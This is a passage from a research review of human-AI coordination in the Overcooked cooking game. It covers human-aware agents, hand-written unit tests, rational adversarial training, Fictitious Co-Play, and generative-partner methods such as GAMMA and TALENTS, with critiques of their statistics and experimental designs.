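Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five layouts with one type of agent: self-play, population-trained or human-aware.

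The human-aware agent scored highest in three layouts. In the other two, it scored about the same as the better of the self-play and population-based training agents. In some cases, people scored significantly more with it than pairs of people did. An analysis of variance, which tests whether groups differ by more than chance would explain, found a significant effect of agent type (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). The human-aware agent outscored the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-based training agent (p < .01).

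This is good evidence that the problem extends to real people, but weaker than the p-values suggest. The 224 in the result shows that the analysis counted games rather than people. Each person played up to five games, and a skilled player probably did well in all of them, so the games were not independent. A reviewer of Carroll and colleagues' paper also pointed out that the error bars were clearly separate in only two layouts.

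The result against self-play also depends on which games are included. The researchers removed 41 games, some because the recording was broken or the person did nothing, and many because the person was not trying to cook. The participants knew that their partner was an AI, and some seemed to be testing it by getting in its way. With all the games included, the human-aware agent still beat population-based training, but its advantage over self-play was no longer significant (p = .06). The paper reports p < .01 for the overall effect in this second analysis, but its F(2,250) = 4.10 gives p ≈ .018. Leaving out saboteurs makes sense for measuring how well agents help people who want help, but someone who deliberately blocks the way is also an unfamiliar partner, and a robust agent should be able to cope with that.

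### How people adapted to the agents

The human-aware agent's advantage was smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues think this is because people learn an agent's habits during a game and work around them, which the proxy human cannot do. This would help the self-play agents most, because their habits are the hardest to get used to.

In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play and population-trained agents always took the same route to the serving area after picking up a soup, even when someone was standing in the way. People noticed this and learned to keep clear. The clone never adjusts to its partner, so the human-aware agent had no chance to learn that a real person might.

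Other differences between the two tests could explain the smaller advantage. The clone resembled the proxy human more than real people, especially in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where it was a poor model of human play. The agents also differed, because Carroll and colleagues improved their training settings after the user study and reran the simulations, but did not repeat the games with people.

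Later studies confirm that people adapt, though they differ on whether it helps. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* tested agents with 130 people. In Coordination Ring, people's best partner was an agent trained with the method from *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021). This agent always moved counterclockwise, and people easily learned to work with that, but it did less well with the proxy human. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people who played several games with an AI partner gradually took over more of the deliveries, but the team's score stayed about the same.

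### Waiting at the wrong pot and colliding in the ring

Carroll and colleagues also watched the games to see what went wrong, and offered their explanations as speculation. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent waited by the top pot while the person filled the bottom one. The human-aware agent had learned to use both pots.

Coordination Ring is a narrow loop, so players going in opposite directions meet head-on. For each part of the job, the self-play and population-trained agents usually acted as if both players would go in the same direction, either clockwise or counterclockwise. People had no such preference, so they often ran into the agent, and the collisions continued until the person gave way. The human-aware agent was more flexible. When carrying a dish to collect a soup, it took the shorter route even if someone was in the way, but when carrying onions, it tended to adapt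 to the person's route.

The ring collisions look like a clash of conventions, because either direction works if the players agree on it. The pot failure is harder to classify, because it could also come from a lack of practice.

Carroll and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted people's actions, using the same loss as in behaviour cloning. The self-play and population-trained agents predicted badly, while the clone and the proxy human did fairly well. The published figures understate the difference because the researchers counted any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, which mostly helped the agents that had given people's actual actions very low probabilities. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) later found that, in three of the layouts, self-play models predicted the moves of people playing together no better than random guessing.

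Carroll and colleagues attribute the self-play agents' poor scores to this, since an agent that expects its partner to behave like itself is using a bad model of a person. But a model can predict people better than chance just because they stand still so often. If a model ignored what was happening in the game, always gave "do nothing" a probability of 58%, and split the rest evenly between the other five actions, its loss on the human recordings would be about 1.36, compared with 1.79 for random guessing.

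### Did the clone help because it was human-like?

The clone may have helped only because its randomness took the agent through more states, in which case an equally random partner that did not behave like a person might have worked just as well. Carroll and colleagues doubted this explanation because the population-trained agents and the joint planner also did badly with the proxy human.

The population-trained agents are weak evidence. There were only three, all with the same type of network, and the training method kept replacing the worst with copies of the best. It did not reward the agents for playing differently from one another, so they may not have led each other into many new states.

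The joint planner is stronger evidence because it needs no practice, so its failure shows that wrong expectations about a partner can be enough to ruin cooperation. This doesn't show that the self-play agents failed for the same reason, because a neural network can have both wrong expectations and too little practice.

The gold-standard agent cannot settle the question either, because it trained with the proxy human and so had practised both with that partner and in the states that the partner led to. The human-aware agent's training raises a similar problem. In four of the five layouts, it played first with a copy of itself and then with the clone, so it had trained with two kinds of partner, while the self-play agent had trained with only one.

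Evidence from 2021 makes the rival explanation more plausible. Knott and colleagues found that the 2019 agents could fail just because unneeded dishes were lying on the counters, an unfamiliar state that can cause failure with any partner. They also warned that a clone acts like a human only in situations similar to those in its recordings, and that training with a single clone gives an agent no incentive to learn how people differ.

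A direct test would compare the clone with an equally random training partner that was not copied from people. One reviewer mentions that Carroll and colleagues ran an extra comparison with "noisy optimality", a model of a partner who aims for the best move but makes random errors. However, the published paper's discussion relies on the population-trained agents and the planner.

Carroll and colleagues proposed a different experiment, in which a single agent would be trained to play in any kitchen. The agent would encounter far more states. Habits that suit one floor plan would no longer be enough, so it might also have to learn general ways of coordinating, closer to those people use.

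If such an agent did well with people, it still wouldn't be clear whether practice in more states or the loss of arbitrary habits was the reason. Later researchers tried both the proposed experiment and a narrower one. In the narrower one, Gessler and colleagues kept the five original kitchens and self-play but started training games from a wider range of states. Training in many kitchens does not remove every arbitrary habit. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* placed self-play agents trained in many kitchens in the bottom-left corner of Coordination Ring, each holding an onion. Some set off clockwise and others counterclockwise.

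## Hand-written tests of single situations in Overcooked, 2021

Most of the evidence from 2017 to 2020 consists of average scores over many games. Knott and colleagues thought these averages were a poor measure of robustness, so they wrote short tests for Overcooked. Each test puts an agent in one awkward situation and checks whether it acts sensibly.

### Why an average hides rare failures

Suppose an agent freezes whenever three unneeded dishes are lying on the counter, which happens in one game out of 200 and lowers the team's score by 100 points. The agent's average score drops by half a point, which nobody would notice. A researcher who runs 100 test games has a 61% chance of never seeing the problem. But if 10,000 people each play one game with the agent, about 50 of them will see it.

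User studies don't solve this, because they are small too. Knott and colleagues found in early experiments that people's play varied so much that they would have needed huge samples to learn anything. People also adapt to an agent, so games recorded before its release don't reliably show the situations it will face later.

Software can also work for almost every input and fail on a few. Programmers check for such failures with unit tests, which run the program on a chosen input and compare its output with the known right answer. Knott and colleagues applied the same idea to agents.

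### How to build a test

The researchers first listed situations that a good player should be able to handle, such as a finished soup left on a counter or a partner who has stopped playing. They gave each one an exact starting position, fixed the partner's behavior, and kept the test only if a person could easily see what the agent should do. The agent passes if it does that within a time limit.

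The tests exclude situations with more than one reasonable action. For example, if a pot needs an onion and the partner is already holding a dish, the agent should get the onion. If the partner's hands are empty, getting either an onion or a dish could be right, so that situation makes a poor test.

To find situations they hadn't thought of, the researchers watched trained agents play and played with them, deliberately doing unusual things. They then wrote more tests based on what they saw.

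Each situation has several versions, with the players and objects in slightly different places, because a neural network may pick up an onion from one counter but ignore one on the next. Tests of ordinary software rarely need such versions. An agent's score is its average success rate over 50 attempts.

The suite covers ten situations. Knott and colleagues separate state tests from partner tests, and they split the partner tests by whether the agent needs to remember what its partner has been doing.

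| Category | Situation | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| State | There is a finished soup on the counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| State | A dish or onion that the agent needs is on the counter | Pick it up |
| State | The agent is holding the wrong object | Put it on the counter |
| State | The agent starts in an unlikely place | Carry on as normal |
| State | There is an unlikely number of objects on the counters | Carry on as normal |
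| Partner | The partner is blocking a dispenser that the agent needs | Take the object from a counter instead |
| Partner | Both players hold the same object, and the partner is closer to using it | Put the object on a counter |
| Partner | The agent is in the partner's way | Move |
| Partner, with memory | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's jobs |
| Partner, with memory | The partner moves at random | Take over the partner's jobs |

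Memory matters in the last two because a single moment of the game looks the same whether the partner is about to pick up a soup or has left the keyboard. The agent can tell the difference only by noticing that the partner hasn't moved for a while.

### Agents trained with models of people

Knott and colleagues mostly followed the 2019 procedure for training with a human model, but they gave their agents recurrent networks, which carry a memory of earlier steps. Their "vanilla" agents therefore already had one of the improvements Carroll and colleagues had recommended. Because the agents did not learn by self-play alone, the results don't show how pure self-play agents would do on the same tests.

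This set-up also makes a private code a less likely explanation for failure, because a human model doesn't learn and so can't develop one with the agent, as pairs of Hanabi agents do. The agent can still come to depend on the model's habits.

Some agents trained with clones like those of 2019, and others with a planning program that the researchers designed by hand and called a Theory of Mind model. At each step, the planner lists the jobs that need doing, chooses one and moves towards it. Its settings control how many jobs it looks ahead, whether it takes its partner's plans into account, how often it pauses, and how readily it steps aside after a collision. Unlike a clone, the planner can find a sensible action in any state.

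The researchers had developed their method on the original Overcooked layouts and worried that it might suit only those, so they designed four new ones for the main experiments:

- Bottleneck has a narrow corridor that only one player can pass through at a time.
- Room is a large empty space where coordination is fairly easy.
- Center Objects has a quick route through the middle, usually with space for only one player.
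- Center Pots puts the pots within easy reach, but players have to find their way around them.

They trained separate agents for each layout, with five seeds for each training method.

### The scores

None of the trained agents scored above 65%. To check whether the tests were unreasonable, Knott and colleagues ran them on the planner with its most capable settings, and it passed most of them. They also published scores, averaged over the four new layouts, for a planner with settings fitted to human play and for the best clones.

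| Player | State tests | Partner tests | Partner tests with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, most capable settings | 86% | 95% | 75% |
| Planner, fitted to human play | 81% | 74% | 53% |
| Best clone for each layout | 21% | 45% | 29% |

The bottom two rows show that players with similar average scores can perform very differently on the state tests. The researchers also measured validation reward, a player's average score with 20 other partners, half of them clones and half planners. The fitted planner averaged 77.7 points and the clones 71.8, but the planner passed 81% of the state tests and the clones only 21%.

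The most capable planner probably has an unfair advantage over the trained agents. The researchers looked for weaknesses in trained agents when adding tests, and both the planner and the tests reflect the researchers' ideas of sensible play. Still, the planner's scores show that the tests are possible to pass and that the trained agents had a lot of room to improve.

The planner scored 75% on the memory tests, even though it has no memory apart from a rule that makes it move at random when it gets stuck. It beat the trained agents, which did have memory. A player can apparently pass many of these tests just by doing the most useful job available, without working out whether its partner is slow or has stopped playing. A low score in this category is therefore weak evidence that an agent failed to understand its partner. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*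 (2025) sets a stricter standard for its own Overcooked experiments, where the best way to play must depend on hidden characteristics of the partner.

### Starting from the middle of human games

Knott and colleagues used the tests to compare three ways of making agents more robust. The simplest, which they called "diverse starts", was to start each training game from a moment in a recorded game between two people. The agent might begin with soup already cooking, objects on the counters and both players halfway through a job.

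They weren't sure this would work. People playing with an agent may get into different situations from people playing with each other, so the agent could end up practising the wrong ones. (Gessler and colleagues later took start states from games between separately trained agents.)

Diverse starts raised test scores for nearly every combination of test category and training partner, but validation reward stayed level or fell. According to the full paper, reward stayed level for agents trained with clones and fell for those trained with planners. But according to Knott and colleagues' conference summary, it stayed level for agents with one training partner and fell for those with 20. Neither account reports an increase, so average reward alone would have given no reason to use diverse starts.

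The paper compares this to image recognition, where training a network to resist misleading images can make it less accurate on ordinary ones. An agent that practises in a wider range of states may simply get less practice in the common ones, which account for most of its average score, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

The higher test scores are good evidence that agents fail partly because they have seen too few states, since diverse starts changed where the games began but not the algorithm, the layout or the training partner. Scores also rose on partner tests, which suggests that some apparent failures to adapt to a partner are failures to cope with an unfamiliar arrangement of the kitchen. But even the agents with diverse starts scored no higher than 65%, and in Center Pots, diverse starts lowered the partner-test scores of agents trained with a planner.

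### Better models and more of them

The other two remedies changed the training partner. Replacing a single clone with a single planner could improve scores on the state tests, but the advantage disappeared once both agents trained with diverse starts. Knott and colleagues suspect that diverse starts already provide whatever robustness the planner adds. This fits the rival explanation of the 2019 results, that the clone helped by taking the agent through more states.

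They also trained agents with groups of 20 partners, choosing one at random for each game. Groups of clones improved both test scores and validation reward, even though the clones had all learned from the same recordings and differed only in their random seeds. Groups of planners usually made no difference or made things worse.

The researchers had expected both kinds of group to help and weren't sure how to explain the result. Their best guess is that the planners differed too much for the agent to learn to play with all of them. Two findings fit this guess. When they trained agents with one planner at a time in Counter Circuit, the results varied widely from planner to planner, and planners with random settings generally made better training partners than planners hand-picked to be as varied as possible. But larger groups of hand-picked planners, up to 500, slowly improved every measure.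 The researchers also mention that a bigger network or longer training might have changed the result.

An agent trained with a mixed group of ten clones and ten planners did about as well on the tests as one trained with 20 clones, but earned much more validation reward. The validation partners were also ten clones and ten planners, so the agent had trained with the same kinds of partner. The whole gain came from one layout, Bottleneck. An average score can therefore go up because the validation partners resemble the training partners, even when the agent is no better at handling anything unusual.

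Knott and colleagues call their conclusions about remedies more preliminary than their main finding, which is that tests reveal things average reward does not. That caution seems right, because several of the averages over the four layouts hide differences between the layouts.

### The limits of hand-picked situations

Even a perfect score would not prove that an agent is robust, because ten situations cover very little of what can happen in the game. The scores also don't measure how often each problem would come up in real play, so an agent that fails half the tests might cause problems in few games or in many. The paper doesn't report whether agents with higher test scores did better with people. Each agent also played only in the layout it trained on.

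Choosing situations by hand is also slow, and it depends on the imagination of whoever writes the tests. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, choose them automatically. Their method works for agents trained by Q-learning, in which each agent estimates the total reward that will follow from each action it could take. Since the agents share a reward, they should roughly agree about how well a game is going to go. For two agents in state s, the disagreement is

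D(s) = | highest estimate of agent 1 − highest estimate of agent 2 |

If one agent's estimate is 100 points and the other's is 20, D is 80, and at least one estimate is badly wrong. The method calculates D for many starting positions and plays out only those with the largest values, typically the top tenth. With more than two agents, it adds up the differences between every pair.

In one game, a "speaker" that can't move has to direct a "listener" to the right landmark. Gross and colleagues counted a result as a failure if it was about as bad as the worst 5% of games from random starting positions. Random testing found 1,250 failures in 25,000 games. A search that used the disagreement measure found 1,008 in 4,444 games.

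Average reward was also a poor guide to failures in another of their games, a version of a coin-collecting game where the agents shared one network. Automatic searches picked starting positions from which the average reward was 10% to 29% higher than from random ones. But the share of failures also rose, from 8.6% to between 13% and 25%, because the chosen positions produced more very good games as well as more very bad ones. Searches without the disagreement measure had the same effect, so the measure wasn't the cause.

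This method can't directly replace the Overcooked tests. PPO's policy outputs probabilities for actions, not estimates of future reward. The usual cooperative versions of PPO that do estimate future reward use one estimator for all the agents, so the agents have no separate estimates that could differ. The method also keeps the original team together, so it doesn't test unfamiliar partners. And because it defines failure as a low score, it can't distinguish agents making incompatible choices from one agent playing badly.

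### The problem of sabotage

Another way to automate testing is to train an adversary, a partner that learns to make the agent fail. Knott and colleagues decided that this wouldn't work in a cooperative game. In Overcooked, the adversary could stand at the serving area for the whole game, and the team would score zero whatever the agent did. The test would be uninformative, and the agent couldn't learn from it. They also doubted that restricting the adversary would help, because an agent trained with a restricted adversary might still do badly with real people.

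Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, propose a restriction that is meant to rule out sabotage without ruling out difficult partners. The adversary has to be rational, which here means that its policy must be a best response to at least one possible partner. If J is the team's score, v the agent under attack, a the adversary and m any possible partner, the adversary's problem is to

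minimise J(v, a), provided that a is a best response to some m

A small game illustrates this. The agent chooses A or B, and the adversary chooses C, D or E. Choosing E gives both players −1 whatever the agent does, so an unrestricted adversary always chooses it. The new rule forbids E because E is never the best reply. If the agent always plays A, the adversary can still choose D, which works badly with A but is the best reply to B. This teaches the agent to play B more often. The agent eventually learns to play A and B equally often, and then averages at least 0.5 with any rational partner.

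### How rational policy gradient works

Checking every possible partner would be impossible in a game like Overcooked. Lauffer and colleagues instead add a second learner, the manipulator, which acts as the adversary's training partner. Training repeats these steps:

1. The adversary plays with the manipulator and changes its policy to increase their shared score.
2. The adversary, with its new policy, plays with the agent under attack.
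3. The algorithm works out how a small change in the manipulator's play would have changed what the adversary learned, then adjusts the manipulator so that the adversary's next lesson will hurt the agent more.

With a and m now standing for the adjustable numbers in the two networks, the first step is

a′ = a + α × (the direction in which changing a increases J(a, m) fastest)

where α is the size of the step. The third step changes m to reduce J(v, a′). The adversary itself is almost always trying to cooperate, but with a partner that teaches it habits the agent can't handle.

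The manipulator could also succeed by keeping the adversary in such a narrow set of situations that the adversary would be helpless when it met the agent. The adversary would then be failing because of unfamiliar states, and researchers would learn little about the agent from the attack. To prevent this, they also give the adversary a little practice with the agent.

In Overcooked, the formal rule on its own may forbid very little. A partner who blocks the serving area all game keeps the score at zero whatever the other player does, so every policy, including sabotage, is a best response to that partner. The training method probably avoids this problem because an adversary learns nothing from a partner who keeps the score at zero, and because its practice with the agent also rewards cooperation. But Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that their method always produces rational policies.

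### What the attacks found

In Cramped Room, a self-play agent scored 240 points, or 12 soups, when paired with a copy of itself. An ordinary adversary just blocked the dish dispenser. The rational adversary exposed a real weakness and reduced the score to 4.6 (rounded down to zero on the Lauffer and colleagues project page). The agent expected the players to move around each other clockwise, but the adversary had learned to go counterclockwise. Each waited for the other to move, so neither could get anything done.

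This is close to one of the hand-written tests, in which the agent is blocking its partner and should move. It also shows how damaging one such failure can be when the same situation recurs. The direction of travel is an arbitrary convention, but the agent only needed to step aside, which didn't require knowing in advance which way its partner would go.

Lauffer and colleagues then used the same idea in training. An existing method called adversarial diversity trains agents to score highly with themselves and badly with each other, in the hope of producing different strategies. In Cramped Room, two agents trained this way each scored 240 with itself, but they scored only 1.25 together because they stood in front of the dish dispenser whenever they met. With rational policy gradient added, the agents scored 240 both with themselves and together, which suggests that good players in this kitchen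 don't have to be incompatible.

When paired with partners from other training runs, the new agents also did better than self-play agents in all the Overcooked layouts tested, and about as well or better in simplified versions of Hanabi. In Forced Coordination, self-play agents often cooperated well with others trained in the same way, but two groups that differed only in the size of their entropy bonus could not work together at all. As with Rainbow in Hanabi, pairing only agents trained with different seeds would not have revealed this failure.

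The results were less impressive in a game where players collect red or green coins and score a point if they meet with matching colours. The researchers changed this game so that players couldn't see each other, then attacked agents trained with several methods. One attack looked for any rational partner that lowered the agent's score. The other looked for partners that a second agent could play well with but the agent under attack could not.

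| Training method | Score in training | Attack on the score | Attack compared with a second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Rational adversarial diversity | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Rational adversarial training | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Rational training against a comparison agent | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The method that did so well in Overcooked was barely better than self-play against the second attack. It seems to do well in Overcooked because its agents adjust to what their partner is doing, which is much harder when the players can't see each other. The two methods in the bottom rows, which train an agent directly against rational adversaries, did much better. The high scores in the third column mean less, because the first attack often missed weaknesses that the second one found.

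Because of the extra learning, adversarial diversity took about three times as long with rational policy gradient as without it. Lauffer and colleagues also used a simpler algorithm than PPO, because PPO's clipping might have interfered with step 3. They didn't test their agents with people, so it's unclear from their results whether training with an adversary helps with human partners.

### An adversary tested with people

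Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) did run that test in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, using a different restriction. They trained a generative model to imitate many agents that cooperate well, then froze it. Their adversary chooses which partner the model generates for the agent, but it can't change the model, so it can't train a partner to sabotage the game.

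The adversary looks for the partner P with the largest regret when paired with the agent C:

regret = J(P, P) − J(P, C)

This is similar to the self-play/cross-play gap, and it steers the adversary towards partners that play well with copies of themselves but badly with the agent. When the researchers had the adversary only minimise the score, it tended to choose useless partners, such as one that stood in a corner.

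Regret alone would not prevent sabotage if the partners could keep learning, because a partner could learn a secret handshake, cooperate with copies that used it and obstruct everyone else. To address this, *ROTATE* (2025) measures regret in each state instead of over a whole game. In a small game designed to encourage sabotage, its partners almost never chose the sabotage action, while partners trained on whole-game regret chose it almost every time in over a third of the states.

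Chaudhary and colleagues trained an agent using a suitably restricted adversary, then tested it with 40 people in two difficult kitchens. In the kitchen that allowed soups made from either onions or tomatoes, teams scored 38% more with this agent than with one trained by the previous best method. In the other, Counter Circuit, scores did not differ significantly, possibly because both agents were close to the best achievable score.

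The adversary would still miss one situation in the hand-written tests, a partner who has stopped playing. Such a partner scores nothing when paired with a copy of itself, so its regret can't be above zero and the adversary gains nothing by choosing it. But people do leave their keyboards, and a good teammate should be able to carry on without them.

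## Training with a varied set of partners: Fictitious Co-Play and its successors

If self-play agents fail with strangers because they have trained with only one partner, then training with many different partners should help, even if none of them plays like a person. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind tested this idea in Overcooked with a method called Fictitious Co-Play, which needs no recordings of human play.

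### Building a pool of partners

Strouse and colleagues wanted training partners with different habits and skill levels. Two players who meet head-on can pass each other on either side, so the partners should include some that go left and some that go right. Their skill should vary because many human players are still learning.

Training has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the seed. Keep three versions of each: one from before training, one from the point where it earned about half its final reward, and the finished agent. Freeze all 96 so that they stop learning.
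2. Train a new agent, choosing its partner at random from the 96 for each game. It learns a best response to the whole pool.

The early versions require no extra training runs, because they come from the same 32 runs. They are frozen, so only the new agent adapts. Unlike the 2019 agents, it has a memory of earlier steps.

The researchers compared this agent with three others. One learned by self-play. Another learned by population play, in which 32 agents learn together in random pairs. The last trained with a clone of human players, as in the 2019 study. All four used the same network and learning algorithm, V-MPO, which, like PPO, learns from games played by the current policy. Only the training partners differed, so the comparison isolates their effect fairly well.

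### Scores with unfamiliar agents

Each agent then played with three groups it had never met:

- a proxy human
- 60 self-play agents from new seeds, with four network designs and three levels of training
- untrained agents, which move more or less at random

The score was the number of soups delivered in 540 steps, averaged over the five original kitchens. The Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered 10.6 soups with the proxy human, 11.2 with the self-play agents and 8.6 with the untrained ones. The agents trained by self-play, by population play and with a clone all did significantly worse with every group of partners. With the proxy human, the clone-trained agent delivered more soups than the self-play agent, as in 2019. It delivered fewer than the Fictitious Co-Play agent, even though it had trained with a partner of the same kind as the proxy human.

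The differences were largest with untrained partners, partly because the Fictitious Co-Play agent had practised with such partners. But one player can make soup alone in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. The other agents seem to have needed a competent partner even for jobs they could have done themselves.

### Variety of skill and variety of seed

Strouse and colleagues trained more agents with altered pools of partners to find out which kind of variety helped. Some pools contained only fully trained partners. Others mixed four network designs, with or without memory and with wide or narrow layers, but still came from 32 training runs.

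| Training pool | With the proxy human | With self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and finished versions | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Finished versions only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Early and finished versions, mixed designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Finished versions only, mixed designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Varying the partners' skill mattered more than varying their seeds. Removing the early versions cut the score with the proxy human by more than half, and the number of partners doesn't explain the drop. An agent trained with only 12 partners of mixed skill, three versions from each of four seeds, delivered 8.4 soups with the proxy human, far more than an agent trained with 32 experts. Going from four seeds to 32 added 2.2 soups, and going from 32 to 128 added almost nothing.

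A third of the self-play agents in the middle column were also untrained. If those 20 scored like the untrained agents in the last column, the agent trained with the full pool delivered about 12.5 soups with the other 40 partners, and the agent trained only with experts delivered about 9.9. By this estimate, training with early versions still helped with competent partners, but more than half of the difference in the middle column came from incompetent ones.

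Practice with 32 independent experts helped less than it should have if incompatible conventions were the main problem in these kitchens, although different seeds may have settled on much the same conventions. It is unclear why adding the early versions helped, just as it was unclear why the clone helped in 2019. A weak partner calls for different responses, such as taking over its jobs, but it also leaves things on counters and stands in doorways, which gives the agent practice in messier kitchens. Under either explanation, narrow partner experience causes much of the failure.

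### Games with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues next recruited 114 people through Prolific, a website for online studies. After a practice game alone, each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, with a series of agents. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly. They earned ten cents for each soup.

People delivered the most soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent (p < 0.001 against each of the others) and the fewest with the self-play agent. The clone-trained and population-play agents fell in between, with no significant difference between them. Judging by the test statistics, training with a clone closed a little over a third of the gap between self-play and Fictitious Co-Play. Training with early versions of partners mattered here too, since people did much worse with an agent that had trained only with finished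 partners (p < 0.001).

This evidence is stronger than the 2019 study's because each person played with every type of agent and the analysis accounted for differences in skill between people.

People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to the self-play agent (p < 0.001), the agent trained only with fully trained partners (p = 0.003) and the population-play agent (p = 0.011). They slightly preferred it to the clone-trained agent (p = 0.047). They liked the clone-trained agent better than the population-play agent (p = 0.003), even though they scored about the same with both, so the number of soups doesn't fully measure how good a partner is.

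Recordings of the games suggest why the scores differed. The Fictitious Co-Play agent spent more time moving than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, probably because it got stuck less often. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others stayed put until the person gave way. In kitchens with two pots, the agent used one about 55% of the time and the other about 45%, close to what people did. All the other agents strongly favoured one pot, the habit that had left the 2019 self-play agents waiting in the wrong place.

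### Half-trained agents and human beginners

The early versions are supposed to stand in for less skilled players, but Biswas, Guan and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Pitfalls of Learning to Cooperate with Self Play Agents*, found that self-play agents learn Overcooked differently from people, and that a partly trained agent behaves very differently from a less skilled person. An untrained network chooses its moves at random, while someone who has just read the rules knows what a soup needs but is slow to make it.

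The criticism doesn't invalidate the results with human partners, but it changes the likely explanation for them. Early versions of the training partners probably help because they expose the agent to delays, clutter and blocked paths, not because they resemble beginners. Real beginners may cause kinds of trouble that the agent never meets in the training pool.

Clones of human players also miss part of what people do, possibly in part because they average over different players. Suppose half the recorded players go round a kitchen clockwise and half go counterclockwise. A single clone trained on all of them may choose each direction half the time, and then dither in a way no person would. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, mapped recorded games by playing style and found gaps in the coverage of both clones and simulated pools.

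Liang and colleagues' tests with people also contradict part of the 2021 result. In Counter Circuit, people averaged 53.5 points with an agent trained with a clone and only 26.2 with a Fictitious Co-Play agent. Liang and colleagues used eight seeds instead of 32, but that alone is unlikely to explain the reversal. In the 2021 experiments, using a pool built from eight seeds lowered the score by only 1.5 soups out of 10.6. The two studies also used different learning algorithms and different recordings of human play. Fictitious Co-Play's advantage over training with human data therefore depends on the set-up. Its advantage over self-play also has limits. Gessler and colleagues later found that it scored poorly in kitchens with hidden recipes.

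### GAMMA and generated partners

Liang and colleagues proposed filling the gaps with a model that generates new partners. Their method, GAMMA, uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress data and reconstruct it. The encoder turns a recorded game into a code z of 16 numbers that describes how one player behaved. The decoder takes the code and what that player has seen and done so far, and predicts the player's next action. Training maximises

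log-probability of the player's actual actions − β × D

where D measures how far the codes stray from a standard bell-shaped distribution and β sets how much that matters. Keeping the codes close to a known distribution means that the researchers can draw a new code from it and get a plausible player.

At the start of each training game, the program draws a new code, and the decoder uses it to play as the cooperative agent's partner. The agent learns with PPO as usual. Codes between those of two recorded players should produce partners with intermediate styles, so the number of different partners is not limited to the size of the pool. Chaudhary and colleagues' adversary picks its partners from this kind of generator.

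The generator can learn from games between simulated agents, human games or both. Liang and colleagues encoded a small set of human games, averaged the codes and generated new partners from codes near that average. They also adjusted the generator to fit the human games.

They tested nine agents with 80 people in two kitchens. Multi-strategy Counter resembles Counter Circuit but has tomatoes as well as onions, and adding the wrong ingredient can ruin a soup. Besides the Fictitious Co-Play pool, they used pools made with two other methods. Maximum entropy training (MEP) rewards pool members for acting differently from one another. CoMeDi trains pool members to score badly together, with a safeguard against sabotage.

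| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play pool | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Generator trained on that pool | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi pool | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| Generator trained on that pool | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| MEP pool | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Generator trained on that pool | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Clone of human players | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generator trained on human games | 59.7 | 77.5 |
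| Generator trained on the MEP pool, then steered by human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The generator roughly doubled the scores of the Fictitious Co-Play agents without any new data, which is good evidence that their pool of training partners was too narrow. It helped less where the pool was already good. In Counter Circuit, its gain over the MEP pool could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Training the generator on human games alone gave mixed results, and in Multi-strategy Counter the best agent's lead over the simple clone was also not significant (p = 0.43).

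A generator also can't produce strategies that are missing from its training data. The CoMeDi pool never learned to use tomatoes, and neither did the generator trained on it. Both agents did badly with people in the kitchen that had tomatoes.

### TALENTS and guessing the partner's type

A GAMMA agent trains with many types of partner without being given their types. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduced TALENTS, which identifies the partner's type in a separate step. It trains a generator much as GAMMA does, then groups the codes into clusters, each representing a type of partner. The agent trains with generated partners of every type and is given the type each time, so it can learn a different response to each.

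With a new partner, the agent has to infer the type. It gives each of the K types a weight, starting with equal weights, and updates them after every action its partner takes:

1. Multiply each type's weight by p^η, where p is the probability that the type gave to the partner's action and η sets how fast the agent learns.
2. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Replace each weight w with (1 − α) × w + α / K, where α is a small number.

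The agent then plays its response to the type with the largest weight. Suppose there are two types, η is 1 and α is 0.1. If the partner's action had a probability of 0.6 under one type and 0.2 under the other, the weights go from 0.5 each to 0.75 and 0.25, and the third step moves them to 0.725 and 0.275. The third step stops any weight from falling to almost zero. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game, an agent without this step kept its first guess and scored less in the second half.

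The tests used a harder cooking game with two recipes, three cooking stations and time limits on orders. The partners were 12 unfamiliar agents, each trained with extra rewards or penalties for particular jobs so that it had preferences of its own. These are the average scores of agents that used a Fictitious Co-Play pool:

| Kitchen | Fictitious Co-Play | GAMMA | TALENTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 427 | 617 | 710 |
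| Hallway | 366 | 538 | 636 |
| Ring | 289 | 395 | 596 |
| Forced Coordination | 56 | 38 | 34 |

The order is reversed in Forced Coordination. The researchers suggest that an agent can earn almost no reward there with a weak partner, so GAMMA and TALENTS, which train with many weak partners, get too little reward to learn from. Unskilled partners were the most valuable part of the 2021 pool, but they can hinder learning when neither player can score alone.

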